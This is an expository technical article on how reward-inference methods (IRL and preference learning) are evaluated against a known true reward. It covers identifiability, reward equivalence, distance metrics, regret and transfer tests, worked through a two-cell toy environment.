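# Evaluating reward inference against a known true reward: metrics, convergence plots and the limits of small environments

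## How a test with a known reward works

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. A reward function assigns that reward and so determines what the agent pursues. A programmer can write the function for a board game in one line, but nobody quite knows how to write one for cleaning a table or merging into traffic. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that rewards are often missing or hard to specify in real applications.

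Reward inference estimates a reward function that would account for data about behaviour or judgement, such as recorded demonstrations or choices between two video clips. To test a method, researchers usually try it first on a problem whose answer they already know. They choose a reward, generate data from it, give the method only the data, and compare the inferred reward with the one they chose.

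### States, actions, rewards and returns

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward may depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the whole step from one state to the next.

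A simple example is a world with two cells, A and B. The state is the cell the agent occupies. At each step the agent picks A or B as the next cell and always arrives there. Every step that ends in B earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. Only four steps are possible, so four numbers describe any reward function in this world. In the order A to A, A to B, B to A, B to B, this reward function is (0, 1, 0, 1).

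A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. In the two-cell world γ is 0.9. An agent that starts in A, moves to B at once and stays there collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that first spends one step in A collects 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the delay lowers its return by 1. When the policy or the environment involves chance, policies are compared by their expected return, the average over everything that might happen. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Here the only optimal policy is to choose B every time.

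### What the methods take in and give out

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Ng and Russell defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Each family of IRL methods therefore requires a further principle for choosing among the rewards that fit.

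*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents a method that takes in recorded trajectories, a list of features for each state, and the transition probabilities. It assumes that the probability of a path grows exponentially with its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely and better paths are much more likely. With random transitions, this holds only approximately. The algorithm adjusts a weight on each feature until the model's expected feature totals match those in the demonstrations. It returns the weights, which define a reward function, and a probability distribution over paths.

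In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) start from a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions, and update it on observed pairs of states and actions. They take the probability of an action to be proportional to exp(αQ\*), where Q\* is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. In the two-cell world under the reward (0, 1, 0, 1), Q\* in cell A is 10 for going to B and 9 for staying. The demonstrator's probability of going to B is therefore about 73% with α = 1 and more than 99% with α = 5. The output is a distribution over rewards, which usually can't be calculated exactly. The algorithm approximates it with a Markov chain, a random walk between neighbouring candidate rewards that spends more time at the more probable ones. The average of the rewards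 visited can serve as the final estimate.

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) requires the ability to act in the environment, but not a table of transition probabilities. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes the method, which alternates between training a classifier and training a policy. The classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from those of the current policy π. It has the fixed form D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where f is a learned function that provides the reward, so training the classifier also trains f. The policy then trains on the updated reward, which makes its steps harder to tell apart from the demonstrator's, and the cycle repeats. The method produces both a reward and a policy.

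*Preference comparisons* don't use demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward from these choices, modelling the probability that the person prefers the first clip as exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)), where S₁ and S₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips. Meanwhile, a policy trains on the current reward estimate and produces new clips to compare. Again, the method produces both a reward and a policy.

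### The test, step by step

The researcher first chooses the *true reward*. It can be very simple. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues used random environments with 16 states and gave a reward of 1 for acting in just one of those states. Ramachandran and Amir drew each state's reward at random, in environments of 10 to 1,000 states. Christiano and colleagues used the scores and rewards that came with Atari games and simulated robots.

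The *demonstrator* is the agent that supplies the data, and it is usually a program. Fu and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded what it did. The demonstrator need not be perfect. Ramachandran and Amir used one agent whose learning they stopped short of the optimum, and another that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. In preference methods, a few lines of code can replace the human judge. Christiano and colleagues used a "synthetic oracle" that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Simulated judges also save labour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) mixes random actions into an expert's behaviour to produce trajectories of varying quality, then uses the true reward to label every pair. Its largest set of 324 trajectories yields 52,326 comparisons, which would take a person a great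 deal of work to label.

The researcher then hides the true reward and runs the method. The environment can still reveal information about the reward. For example, if an episode ends when a simulated robot falls over, the episode's length indicates that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues modified their robot tasks to remove such hints. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) turned off early endings in the benchmark tasks for *imitation*, their open-source library of reward-learning and imitation-learning algorithms. They warn that variable-length episodes have confounded earlier evaluations.

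The method returns a *recovered reward*, and the last step is to compare it with the true one, which is where most of the difficulty lies. A researcher can compare the two functions' values directly or compare the behaviour they lead to. Ramachandran and Amir reported both: the distance between the two lists of numbers, and the value the learned policy loses, as measured by the true reward.

The documentation of the imitation library has a tutorial, *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that goes through the whole procedure on a small grid called Cliffworld. The grid is seven squares wide and four high, and an episode lasts 40 steps. At every step, with probability 0.3, a wind pushes the agent towards the top row. The agent earns reward only in the top row, and most of all in the top right-hand corner. (A poor policy can finish with a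 negative total, so some squares must carry a penalty.)

The code computes a policy for this reward and samples 128 episodes from it, with an average return of 325.1. This policy is the demonstrator. The inference method is a later relative of Ziebart's, maximum causal entropy IRL, and the code runs it three times:

| Form of the recovered reward | Data | Average true return of the resulting policy |
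|---|---|---|
| Linear in the square's coordinates | Exact visiting frequencies | 115.9 |
| Small neural network | Exact visiting frequencies | 324.8 |
| Small neural network | Ten sampled episodes | 325.7 |

The linear version fails because no linear function of the two coordinates has the shape of this reward, so even exact data could not help it. Both networks match the demonstrator. The run on ten episodes scores 0.9 higher than the run on exact frequencies, but returns vary by 8 or 9 from one episode to the next, so a gap of that size over 128 episodes is noise.

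Judged by return, the network has recovered the reward, but the closing note of the Cliffworld tutorial describes the learned reward as "quite different" from the true one. Squares below the top row earn nothing under the true reward, but the learned reward gives them almost as much as the top row because the wind will soon carry the agent up from there. The policy still visits the squares in virtually the same proportions as the demonstrator. Whether the method succeeded on Cliffworld therefore depends on whether one compares returns, rewards or visit frequencies.

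### Why researchers use the test, and what it takes for granted

When a method infers the rewards of real people, there is no known reward to compare the answer with. Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles, and estimated how much the drivers minded different kinds of road and turn. They couldn't check these estimates directly, so they tested the model on trips they had kept back. Its most likely route shared on average 78.8% of the distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. This is decent evidence that the model can predict routes, but much weaker evidence that it estimated the costs correctly, since different costs can favour the same road. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. They can score an agent numerically only if they know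 the reward, but their method would be of practical use precisely where they don't. For a task like a backflip, they relied on human judgement and videos.

A known reward also lets researchers measure how badly a method fails. When Gleave and colleagues benchmarked their own implementation of AIRL, its policy earned 3,444 on a simulated running robot, close to the expert's 3,465. On a four-legged "ant" it earned −110, while the expert earned 2,408 and a random policy −356. Fu and colleagues had reported good results on an ant, but they used a customised version. Discrepancies like this are easy to miss without a common measure. Arora and Doshi consider measures that need the true reward suited to "formative evaluations", which check a method still under development.

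A test with a known reward relies on assumptions that it cannot check. It assumes that a reward function produced the data, which is true by construction for a simulated agent but an open question for a taxi driver. Often it also assumes that the demonstrator chooses exactly as the method expects. In the Cliffworld code, the routine that computes the demonstrator's policy comes from the same module as the inference algorithm, so the method's model of the demonstrator is exactly right. When that model is wrong, the inferred reward can be badly wrong too.

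Preference tests have the same weakness. According to *SP3O* (2026), most work in the area assumes that a judge compares clips by their summed reward. Knox and colleagues disputed in 2022 that people judge this way. When two clips have equal sums, people may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. A synthetic oracle that adds up rewards cannot reveal this problem. It may also miss useful feedback that people give. On some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, agents that learned from human feedback did better than agents that trained on the true reward, possibly because people also gave credit for progress along the way. A good result with a simulated demonstrator therefore supports only the claim that the method works if people behave like the simulation.

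### Three recovered rewards for the two-cell world

Cliffworld is small, but 28 squares and a wind are already too much to check by hand. The two-cell world is not. Suppose that its true reward is the one given above, and that three different methods, having seen data from it, return the following:

| Reward | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
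| Cycling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negated | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The shaped reward gives +10 for entering B, −10 for leaving it, and 0 for staying in either cell. The cycling reward gives a reward only for the step from A to B. The negated reward gives −1 for every step that ends in B. The cycling reward matches the true reward on three of the four possible steps, the negated reward on two and the shaped reward on one, but that count is informative only if two rewards must have identical numbers to be the same.

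## When two reward functions count as the same

A method that is given only behaviour can't recover the exact values of the true reward, except by luck, because too many rewards fit the same data. Ruling out the reward that is zero everywhere helps little. Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and described the whole set of rewards that make a known policy optimal.

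### How many rewards fit one policy

In the two-cell world the set takes two lines to write down. Suppose that the demonstrator always chooses B, and let AA, AB, BA and BB stand for the rewards of the four steps. The policy is optimal if the agent never gains by departing from it once, in either cell. (If no single departure gains anything, no combination of departures does either.)

In cell A, following the policy returns AB + 9·BB, and waiting there for one step first returns AA + 0.9·(AB + 9·BB). In cell B, following the policy returns 10·BB, and one excursion to A returns BA + 0.9·(AB + 9·BB). Subtraction gives the cost of each departure:

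- Staying once in A costs 0.1·AB + 0.9·BB − AA.
- Leaving B once costs 1.9·BB − 0.9·AB − BA.

A reward fits the demonstrator if neither loss from deviating is negative. These two inequalities on four numbers have a very large set of solutions. Both losses are 1 under the true reward and under the shaped reward, so no amount of watching this demonstrator could distinguish the two. Under the cycling reward the losses are 0.1 and −0.9. An agent would gain by leaving B, so the data exclude this reward. They also exclude the negated reward, under which both losses are −1.

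Larger problems work the same way, with one inequality for each alternative action in each state. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) follows Brown and Niekum in calling the set of rewards that satisfy these inequalities a "behavioural equivalence class", and measures ambiguity by the volume of the set that fits the data.

Ng and Russell used a heuristic to pick one reward out of the set, choosing the one that separates the demonstrator's policy most sharply from worse policies. This gives a unique answer, but the extra precision comes from the heuristic, not the data. A researcher who then compares the inferred reward's values with the true reward's is partly testing whether the true reward happens to resemble the ones the heuristic selects.

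A noisy demonstrator reveals more, because the frequency of its errors depends on how much reward they lose, but its behaviour still doesn't determine a unique reward function. A maximum-entropy demonstrator, for example, maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities, log π(a|s), works as a reward that reproduces its behaviour exactly. The only other rewards that do so have the form log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s')], where ν is any function of the state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

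In the two-cell world, with the true reward and a bonus weight of 1, this demonstrator chooses B about 73% of the time in either cell. The log-probability reward is therefore −0.31 for every step to B and −1.31 for every step to A. Both values equal the true reward minus 1.31.

The same problem arises in econometrics with dynamic discrete choice models, in which people maximise a reward plus random private shocks. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with suitable scaling, these models and maximum-entropy IRL predict identical behaviour. The classic remedy, from Magnac and Thesmar (2002), is to assume that we know the reward of one action in every state. If we know that each step to A earns 0, then ν must be 13.1 in both cells, and we recover the true reward exactly. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward still reproduces the behaviour, so we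 can't detect the mistake from the behaviour.

### Three changes that keep the order of policies

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because many changes to a reward never affect which of two policies has the higher expected return.

*Positive scaling* multiplies the reward by a constant c > 0, so every return becomes c times as large. If we triple the true reward, the returns of 10 and 9 from cell A become 30 and 27.

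*Potential shaping* comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of every step from s to s'. Over a trajectory that starts in s₀, the additions sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every term cancels except the first, which depends only on the starting state. No policy can influence that state, so all returns from it shift by the same amount.

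The shaped reward is the true reward with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10:

- A to A: 0 + 0 − 0 = 0
- A to B: 1 + 9 − 0 = 10
- B to A: 0 + 0 − 10 = −10
- B to B: 1 + 9 − 10 = 0

The agent receives an extra reward of 9 on arriving in B and loses 10 at the next step. Discounting reduces that loss to 9, so the two changes cancel when the agent starts in A. Going straight to B still returns 10, and waiting one step first still returns 9. When the agent starts in B, every return is 10 lower than before.

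If Φ is the same in every state, shaping just adds a constant to the reward at each step, as in the log-probability reward. In tasks that can end early, such a constant can change the agent's incentives. An agent that loses 1 at every step has an incentive to finish quickly, while one that gains 1 has an incentive to carry on. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require Φ to be 0 in terminal states, which prevents this.

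Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in hand-made reward shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. The cycling reward has this kind of bug because it gives the agent a bonus for entering B but no penalty for leaving, so the best plan is to keep leaving and re-entering.

*Next-state redistribution*, which Skalse and colleagues introduced, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the floor in the two-cell world is slippery, so that each choice succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise the agent ends up in the other cell. An agent in A that chooses B then earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. A different reward function could give it 0 for reaching B and 9 for ending up in A, and the average would still be 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Expected returns depend only on these averages, so no policy's expected return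 changes. An outcome with probability zero has no weight in the average, so its reward can take any value.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by positive scaling, potential shaping and next-state redistribution. The result applies to environments with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can reach every state.

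The two departure costs show why this is plausible. In the two-cell world, the return of any policy equals the return of always choosing B, minus one cost each time the policy stays in A and the other each time it leaves B, with later costs discounted. The order of policies therefore depends only on the two costs, and multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change it. Of the four numbers in the reward, Φ(A) and Φ(B) account for two and the scale for a third. A reward orders policies the same way as the true reward if and only if its two costs are equal and positive.

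### Five things that "it recovered the reward" can mean

The strictest claim is that the two rewards are numerically equal. The shaped reward and the tripled reward both fail this test, although each leads to the same optimal behaviour as the original.

A weaker claim is that the rewards are *equivalent under any dynamics*, meaning they rank policies the same way whatever the transition probabilities are. Scaling and shaping both qualify, since neither argument above uses transition probabilities. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any other change may lead to worse policies unless one knows more about the environment.

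The discount factor has to stay fixed. Shaping the true reward with Φ(B) = 20 instead of 10, still at a discount of 0.9, gives (0, 19, −20, −1). If an agent is then trained on this reward with a discount of 0.99, staying in B gives a reward of −1 at every step, and a round trip from A gives 19 − 0.99 × 20 = −0.8. The best policy is therefore to stay in A forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

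Third, the rewards may give *the same ordering of policies in this environment*. By this standard, next-state redistribution also counts as harmless. In the original two-cell world, where every choice succeeds, adding 100 to the true reward for choosing A and landing in B doesn't change the order of policies, because this never happens. On the slippery floor, it happens one time in ten. Choosing A then gives an average reward of 10 and choosing B only 0.9, which reverses the order of all policies.

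With a larger payment, a much smaller slip would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version: if redistribution can't be detected from the data, then after any change in the dynamics, however slight, the data are compatible with two rewards that are as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. This worst-case result relies on rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action, and a method won't necessarily infer a payment of 100 for something it has never observed. Data from several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee transfer, even without determining the reward completely.

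The next criterion is that two rewards have *the same optimal policies*. The reward (0, 1, −5, 1), which is the true reward with a penalty of 5 for leaving B, meets this criterion. The departure costs are 1 and 6, so always choosing B is still the only optimal policy, but the order of the other policies has changed. For an agent that starts in A, moving back and forth between the cells returns 5.26 under the true reward and staying in A returns 0. With the penalty, moving back and forth returns −18.4, so staying in A ranks higher. This change doesn't matter to a perfect optimiser, but real training often stops short of the optimum, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering.

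The loosest claim is that the recovered reward leads to the same behaviour as the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator starts in B and stays there, and a method returns (1, 0, 0, 1), which gives 1 for staying in either cell. An agent that starts in B and trains on this reward will copy the demonstrator perfectly. If it starts in A, it will stay there. This error can't be corrected from the demonstrations, which contain nothing about A.

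"Same behaviour" is the weakest of the five only if the demonstrator is optimal. If the demonstrator is noisy, "same behaviour" requires matching its action probabilities in every state, which is stricter than matching the order of policies. For example, doubling the true reward keeps the order of policies the same, but the Boltzmann demonstrator with α = 1 then chooses B 88% of the time instead of 73%.

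The claim a researcher should test depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's real ones for imitation, but the match matters when the aim is to understand what the demonstrator wants. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses another criterion, requiring only that the agents who respond to a leader's strategy would choose approximately the same best responses under the inferred reward as under the true one, rather than exact recovery.

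### What each kind of data can settle

Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains ambiguous when a method has unlimited data and a correct model of how the demonstrator or judge behaves. Their results put a ceiling on what any method can recover:

| Data | What stays undetermined | Strongest claim the data can support |
|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Same optimal policies |
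| Trajectories of an optimal demonstrator | The above, and much of the reward in states it never visits | Same behaviour |
| Action probabilities of a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy demonstrator | Potential shaping and next-state redistribution | Same ordering in this environment |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ in all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps | Same ordering in this environment |
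| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards of impossible steps | Equal numbers for every possible step |

An optimal demonstrator therefore reveals little about how the true reward orders policies. Skalse and Abate show that, except in an environment with one state and two actions, there are always rewards that have the same optimal policies but order the other policies differently. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that with Boltzmann or maximum-entropy data, a method that models the demonstrator correctly is guaranteed to recover the right ordering.

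The strong result for clips relies on very flexible comparisons, including single steps against empty clips, and on the exact form of the noise. A judge who never errs gives less information than one who errs in the Boltzmann way. Suppose every clip in a task contains one rewarded step, worth 0, 1 or 3. A perfect judge would rank the clips the same way if the top reward were 1.5 instead of 3. But if the agent must choose between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or the top reward, the gamble averages 1.5 when the top reward is 3 and 0.75 when it is 1.5. The best action therefore differs, and no number of perfect comparisons will reveal which case holds. A Boltzmann judge (with an inverse temperature of 1) would prefer the top reward to 1 in 88% of comparisons when it is 3 and 62% when it is 1.5, so enough comparisons would distinguish the two cases. Christiano and colleagues' synthetic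 oracle is a perfect judge.

With finite data, a method may fall well short of these ceilings. The Boltzmann demonstrator with α = 5 chooses A in roughly one step out of 150, so 100 recorded steps may include none of these errors, and a researcher needs their frequency to infer how much reward they lose. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* gives an error bound for exact recovery that grows as the rarest action becomes less likely, exponentially in the worst case.

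### Why raw distances mislead

The simplest way to score a recovered reward is to measure how far its values are from the true ones. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. More generally, the Lp distance is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute differences, each raised to the power p.

The shaped reward differs from the true one by (0, 9, −10, −1), so its L2 distance is √182, or 13.49. The cycling reward differs by 1 in one place, so its distance is 1. The negated reward differs by 2 in two places, so its distance is √8, or 2.83. The shaped reward is the only one of the three equivalent to the true reward, but raw distance puts it furthest away, much further than the negated reward, which makes the true optimal policy the worst one. Other choices of p give the same order. The three distances are 20, 1 and 4 with L1, which adds the absolute differences,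 and 10, 1 and 2 with the largest single difference.

Scale alone can make the distance between two rewards misleading. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that a reward and a large multiple of it can be any distance apart although they order policies the same way, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together although they order policies in opposite ways. Multiplying the true reward by three moves it 2.83 from the original, exactly as far as negating it does.

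One could first divide each reward by its own length, the square root of the sum of its squares. This corrects the scale and leaves the shaping:

| Reward | Cost of staying once in A | Cost of leaving B once | L2 distance from the true reward | L2 distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trebled | 3 | 3 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Shaped | 1 | 1 | 13.49 | 1.00 |
| Cycling | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
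| Negated | −1 | −1 | 2.83 | 2.00 |

The negated reward is now the furthest from the true reward, as it should be, but the cycling reward is still closer than the shaped one. To rank them correctly, a distance must also remove the shaping, which is the purpose of canonicalisation in the EPIC distance. Alternatively, researchers can skip comparing reward values and train a policy on the recovered reward, then measure how much true reward it earns.

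## Judging a recovered reward by the behaviour it produces

A researcher who trains a policy on the recovered reward and scores it by the true reward needn't correct for shaping or scale, since neither changes which policy is best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the "rollout method" and trace it to the earliest work on IRL. (A rollout is one recorded run of a policy.)

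### Regret and its relatives

*Regret* is the true return that an agent loses by following a policy optimised for the recovered reward. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, π\* an optimal policy for the true reward, and π̂ an optimal policy for the recovered one. Then

regret = J(π\*) − J(π̂).

The recovered reward serves only to produce π̂, and the true reward scores both policies.

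In the two-cell world, the best return from A is 10. An agent that optimises the cycling reward alternates between A and B and collects true rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Its return is 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so its regret is 4.74. An agent that optimises the negated reward stays in A and collects nothing, so its regret is 10. With the shaped reward, the agent moves to B and stays there, so its regret is 0. Regret therefore ranks the three rewards correctly, which the raw distances did not.

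*Expected value difference* is the same quantity under another name. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits it to Levine and colleagues (2011) and applies it to a method that returns a distribution over rewards. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also draws rewards from a distribution, finds the optimal policy for each draw and measures how much true return that policy loses. Measuring lost return allows comparison between methods whose rewards have different mathematical forms.

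When a method returns a distribution over rewards, averaging their regrets can give a different result from taking the regret of the average reward. Suppose a Bayesian method gives equal probability to the trebled reward (0, 3, 0, 3) and the negated reward (0, −1, 0, −1). The trebled reward has a regret of 0 and the negated reward a regret of 10, so the average regret is 5. But the average of the two rewards is (0, 1, 0, 1), which is the true reward and has a regret of 0.

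*Inverse learning error* covers every starting state. Arora and Doshi define it as the norm of the difference between two value functions, ‖V(π\*) − V(π̂)‖, where a value function lists a policy's true return from each state. In the two-cell world, the value function is (10, 10) for the optimal policy and (5.26, 4.74) for the policy that the cycling reward produces. The differences are 4.74 and 5.26, so the error under the L2 norm is 7.08.

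The table adds the earlier reward for staying in either cell, (1, 0, 0, 1):

| Recovered reward | Resulting policy | Regret from A | Regret from B | Inverse learning error (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | Always go to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycling | Always switch cells | 4.74 | 5.26 | 7.08 |
| Stay-put | Never switch cells | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Negated | Always go to A | 10 | 10 | 14.14 |

The stay-put reward does worse than the cycling reward from A and better from B, but both average 5 over the two starts. A regret figure therefore means little without the distribution of starting states.

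### What these measures require, and how to scale them

All three measures require the true reward, a way to run or simulate the environment, and an optimal policy for each reward. Inverse learning error also requires the value of both policies in every state, which is practical only in small problems.

In larger tasks nobody knows the optimal policy, so researchers substitute one trained on the true reward. The estimated regret can then be negative. The Cliffworld network that learned from ten episodes, for example, has an estimated regret of −0.6. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes the absolute value of the difference, which would make this small gain look like a small loss.

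Regret is measured in the units of the true reward, so tripling that reward triples the regret. Inverse learning error can also grow with the number of states. If a policy's value is 1 below optimal from every starting state, the L2 error is 10 with 100 states and 100 with 10,000 states, although the largest loss from any state is 1 in both cases.

To compare results across tasks, researchers usually rescale returns between two fixed points. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use

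scaled return = (J(π̂) − J(reference policy)) / (J(policy trained on the true reward) − J(reference policy)).

The reference policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the true reward scores 1. The choice of reference can change how good a result looks. In the two-cell world, the cycling reward's policy, starting from A, scores 0.53 if the reference always goes to A, which makes it look about halfway to optimal. If the reference picks cells at random, which returns 5, the same policy scores only 0.05 and looks barely better than chance.

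Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also clip each run's score to lie between −1 and 1, to keep their plots readable. This can conceal a disaster. Three runs with scores of 1, 1 and −8 average −2, but after clipping they average 0.33. (The authors plot the unclipped returns in an appendix.)

Regret can also be zero because of the environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies then earn the same return, so even a policy optimised for the negated reward has zero regret.

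### Comparing the policies themselves

Another option is to measure how often the two policies would act differently. *Total variation* does this for one state by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the policies' action probabilities. It is 0 if the policies agree and 1 if they never choose the same action. It requires the demonstrator's policy but not its reward, and needs no rescaling.

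Measuring the mismatch requires a weight for each state. The cycling reward's policy agrees with the optimal one in A and disagrees in B, so equal weights give a mismatch of 0.5. Weighting each state by its discounted share of the demonstrator's time, starting from A, gives 0.9, because the demonstrator spends nearly all its time in B. Using the learned policy's time instead gives 0.47.

A simpler measure, which Arora and Doshi call *learned behaviour accuracy*, needs only the recorded data. It is the percentage of demonstrated state-action pairs that the learned policy reproduces. Suppose the demonstrator starts in A, moves to B and stays there, for 100 steps in all. The stay-put reward's policy reproduces 99 of these 100 choices, and the cycling reward's policy reproduces one. Yet from A, the stay-put policy has a regret of 10 and the cycling policy 4.74, because the one choice the stay-put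 policy gets wrong is the move from A to B, which leads to all the reward. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare values because a difference in just one state may be crucial to the task.

Policy mismatch can also be too strict. Two policies may take different routes of equal length to the same goal, so their mismatch is positive even though the regret is zero. Noisy policies also differ when only the scale of the reward changes. With α = 1, the total variation between the Boltzmann policies for the true reward and the tripled reward is 0.22.

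In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) measure the mismatch between Boltzmann policies with the KL divergence, the average log ratio of their action probabilities. They weight each state by how often the observed agent has visited it, because rarely visited states supply little data to learn from. They consider this a stronger test than regret, which requires only that the best action be correct, but a weaker one than a norm on the rewards or action values.

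### A good reward can fail

If a policy scores badly, the recovered reward may still be right, because the algorithm that trained the policy may have failed to optimise that reward. Gleave and colleagues call this a false negative.

In an extreme example, shaping the true reward with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −20 gives (0, −17, 20, 3). Both departure costs are still 1, so this reward is equivalent to the true one. But an optimiser that considers only the next reward will stay in A, because moving to B gives an immediate reward of −17. Its regret is 10. The same optimiser would go straight to B under the true reward, so a control run on the true reward wouldn't reveal the problem.

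A better check is to score the demonstrator by the recovered reward too. Under (0, −17, 20, 3), going to B and staying there returns 10, while the trained policy returns 0. Training missed a better policy, so its result is weak evidence about the reward. Under the cycling reward, the trained policy returns 5.26 and the demonstrator only 1, so the optimiser worked and the reward is wrong.

### A wrong reward can pass

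The opposite error is a false positive, in which a wrong reward produces the right behaviour in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues illustrate it with a separate example that has three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C. The recovered reward also ranks A first, but puts C above B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, and no test of its behaviour will reveal the error. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

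A second example from the same paper is a three-by-three grid with two reward functions, Path and Cliff. When every move succeeds, the optimal policy for both goes along the middle row. Cliff also has a penalty of 4 for falling off the edge. When moves can slip, Cliff's optimal policy goes along the top row and accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from the edge. The rollout method could therefore make the two rewards look equivalent only when moves cannot slip.

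An inference method can have low regret even if it has learned almost nothing about preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an agent that is itself still learning, and assume only that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, with a single state, the method can give all the reward to whichever action the agent took last, which provides no information about how the other actions compare. The method's total regret still exceeds the agent's own by at most 1. The researchers also prove that, for this kind of agent, no method can guarantee that its average error will shrink to zero on either of the stronger measures.

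### Testing the reward in changed dynamics

One remedy for false positives is a *transfer test*, in which the evaluator changes the environment's dynamics, trains a policy on the recovered reward in the changed environment, and measures the policy's regret there. Gleave and colleagues credit this refinement to Fu and colleagues' work on AIRL. In the three-state example, the evaluator would block the way to A.

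In the two-cell world, the reward with an extra 100 for choosing A and landing in B is a similar case. Its regret is 0 on the dry floor but 8 on the slippery one. There, an agent that optimises this reward always chooses A and reaches B only by accident, so it earns a true return of 1, while always choosing B earns 9. The shaped reward has a regret of 0 on both floors.

A transfer test covers only the changes that the researcher tries. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the worst case over a whole set of dynamics P:

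max over P of [V\*(P) − V(P, π̂)],

where V\*(P) is the best value available in P under the true reward and π̂ is the policy that the recovered reward produces there. (Their values include a bonus for random choices, as in maximum-entropy IRL.) For the reward with the extra 100, leaving the bonus aside, the worst case over the two floors is 8.

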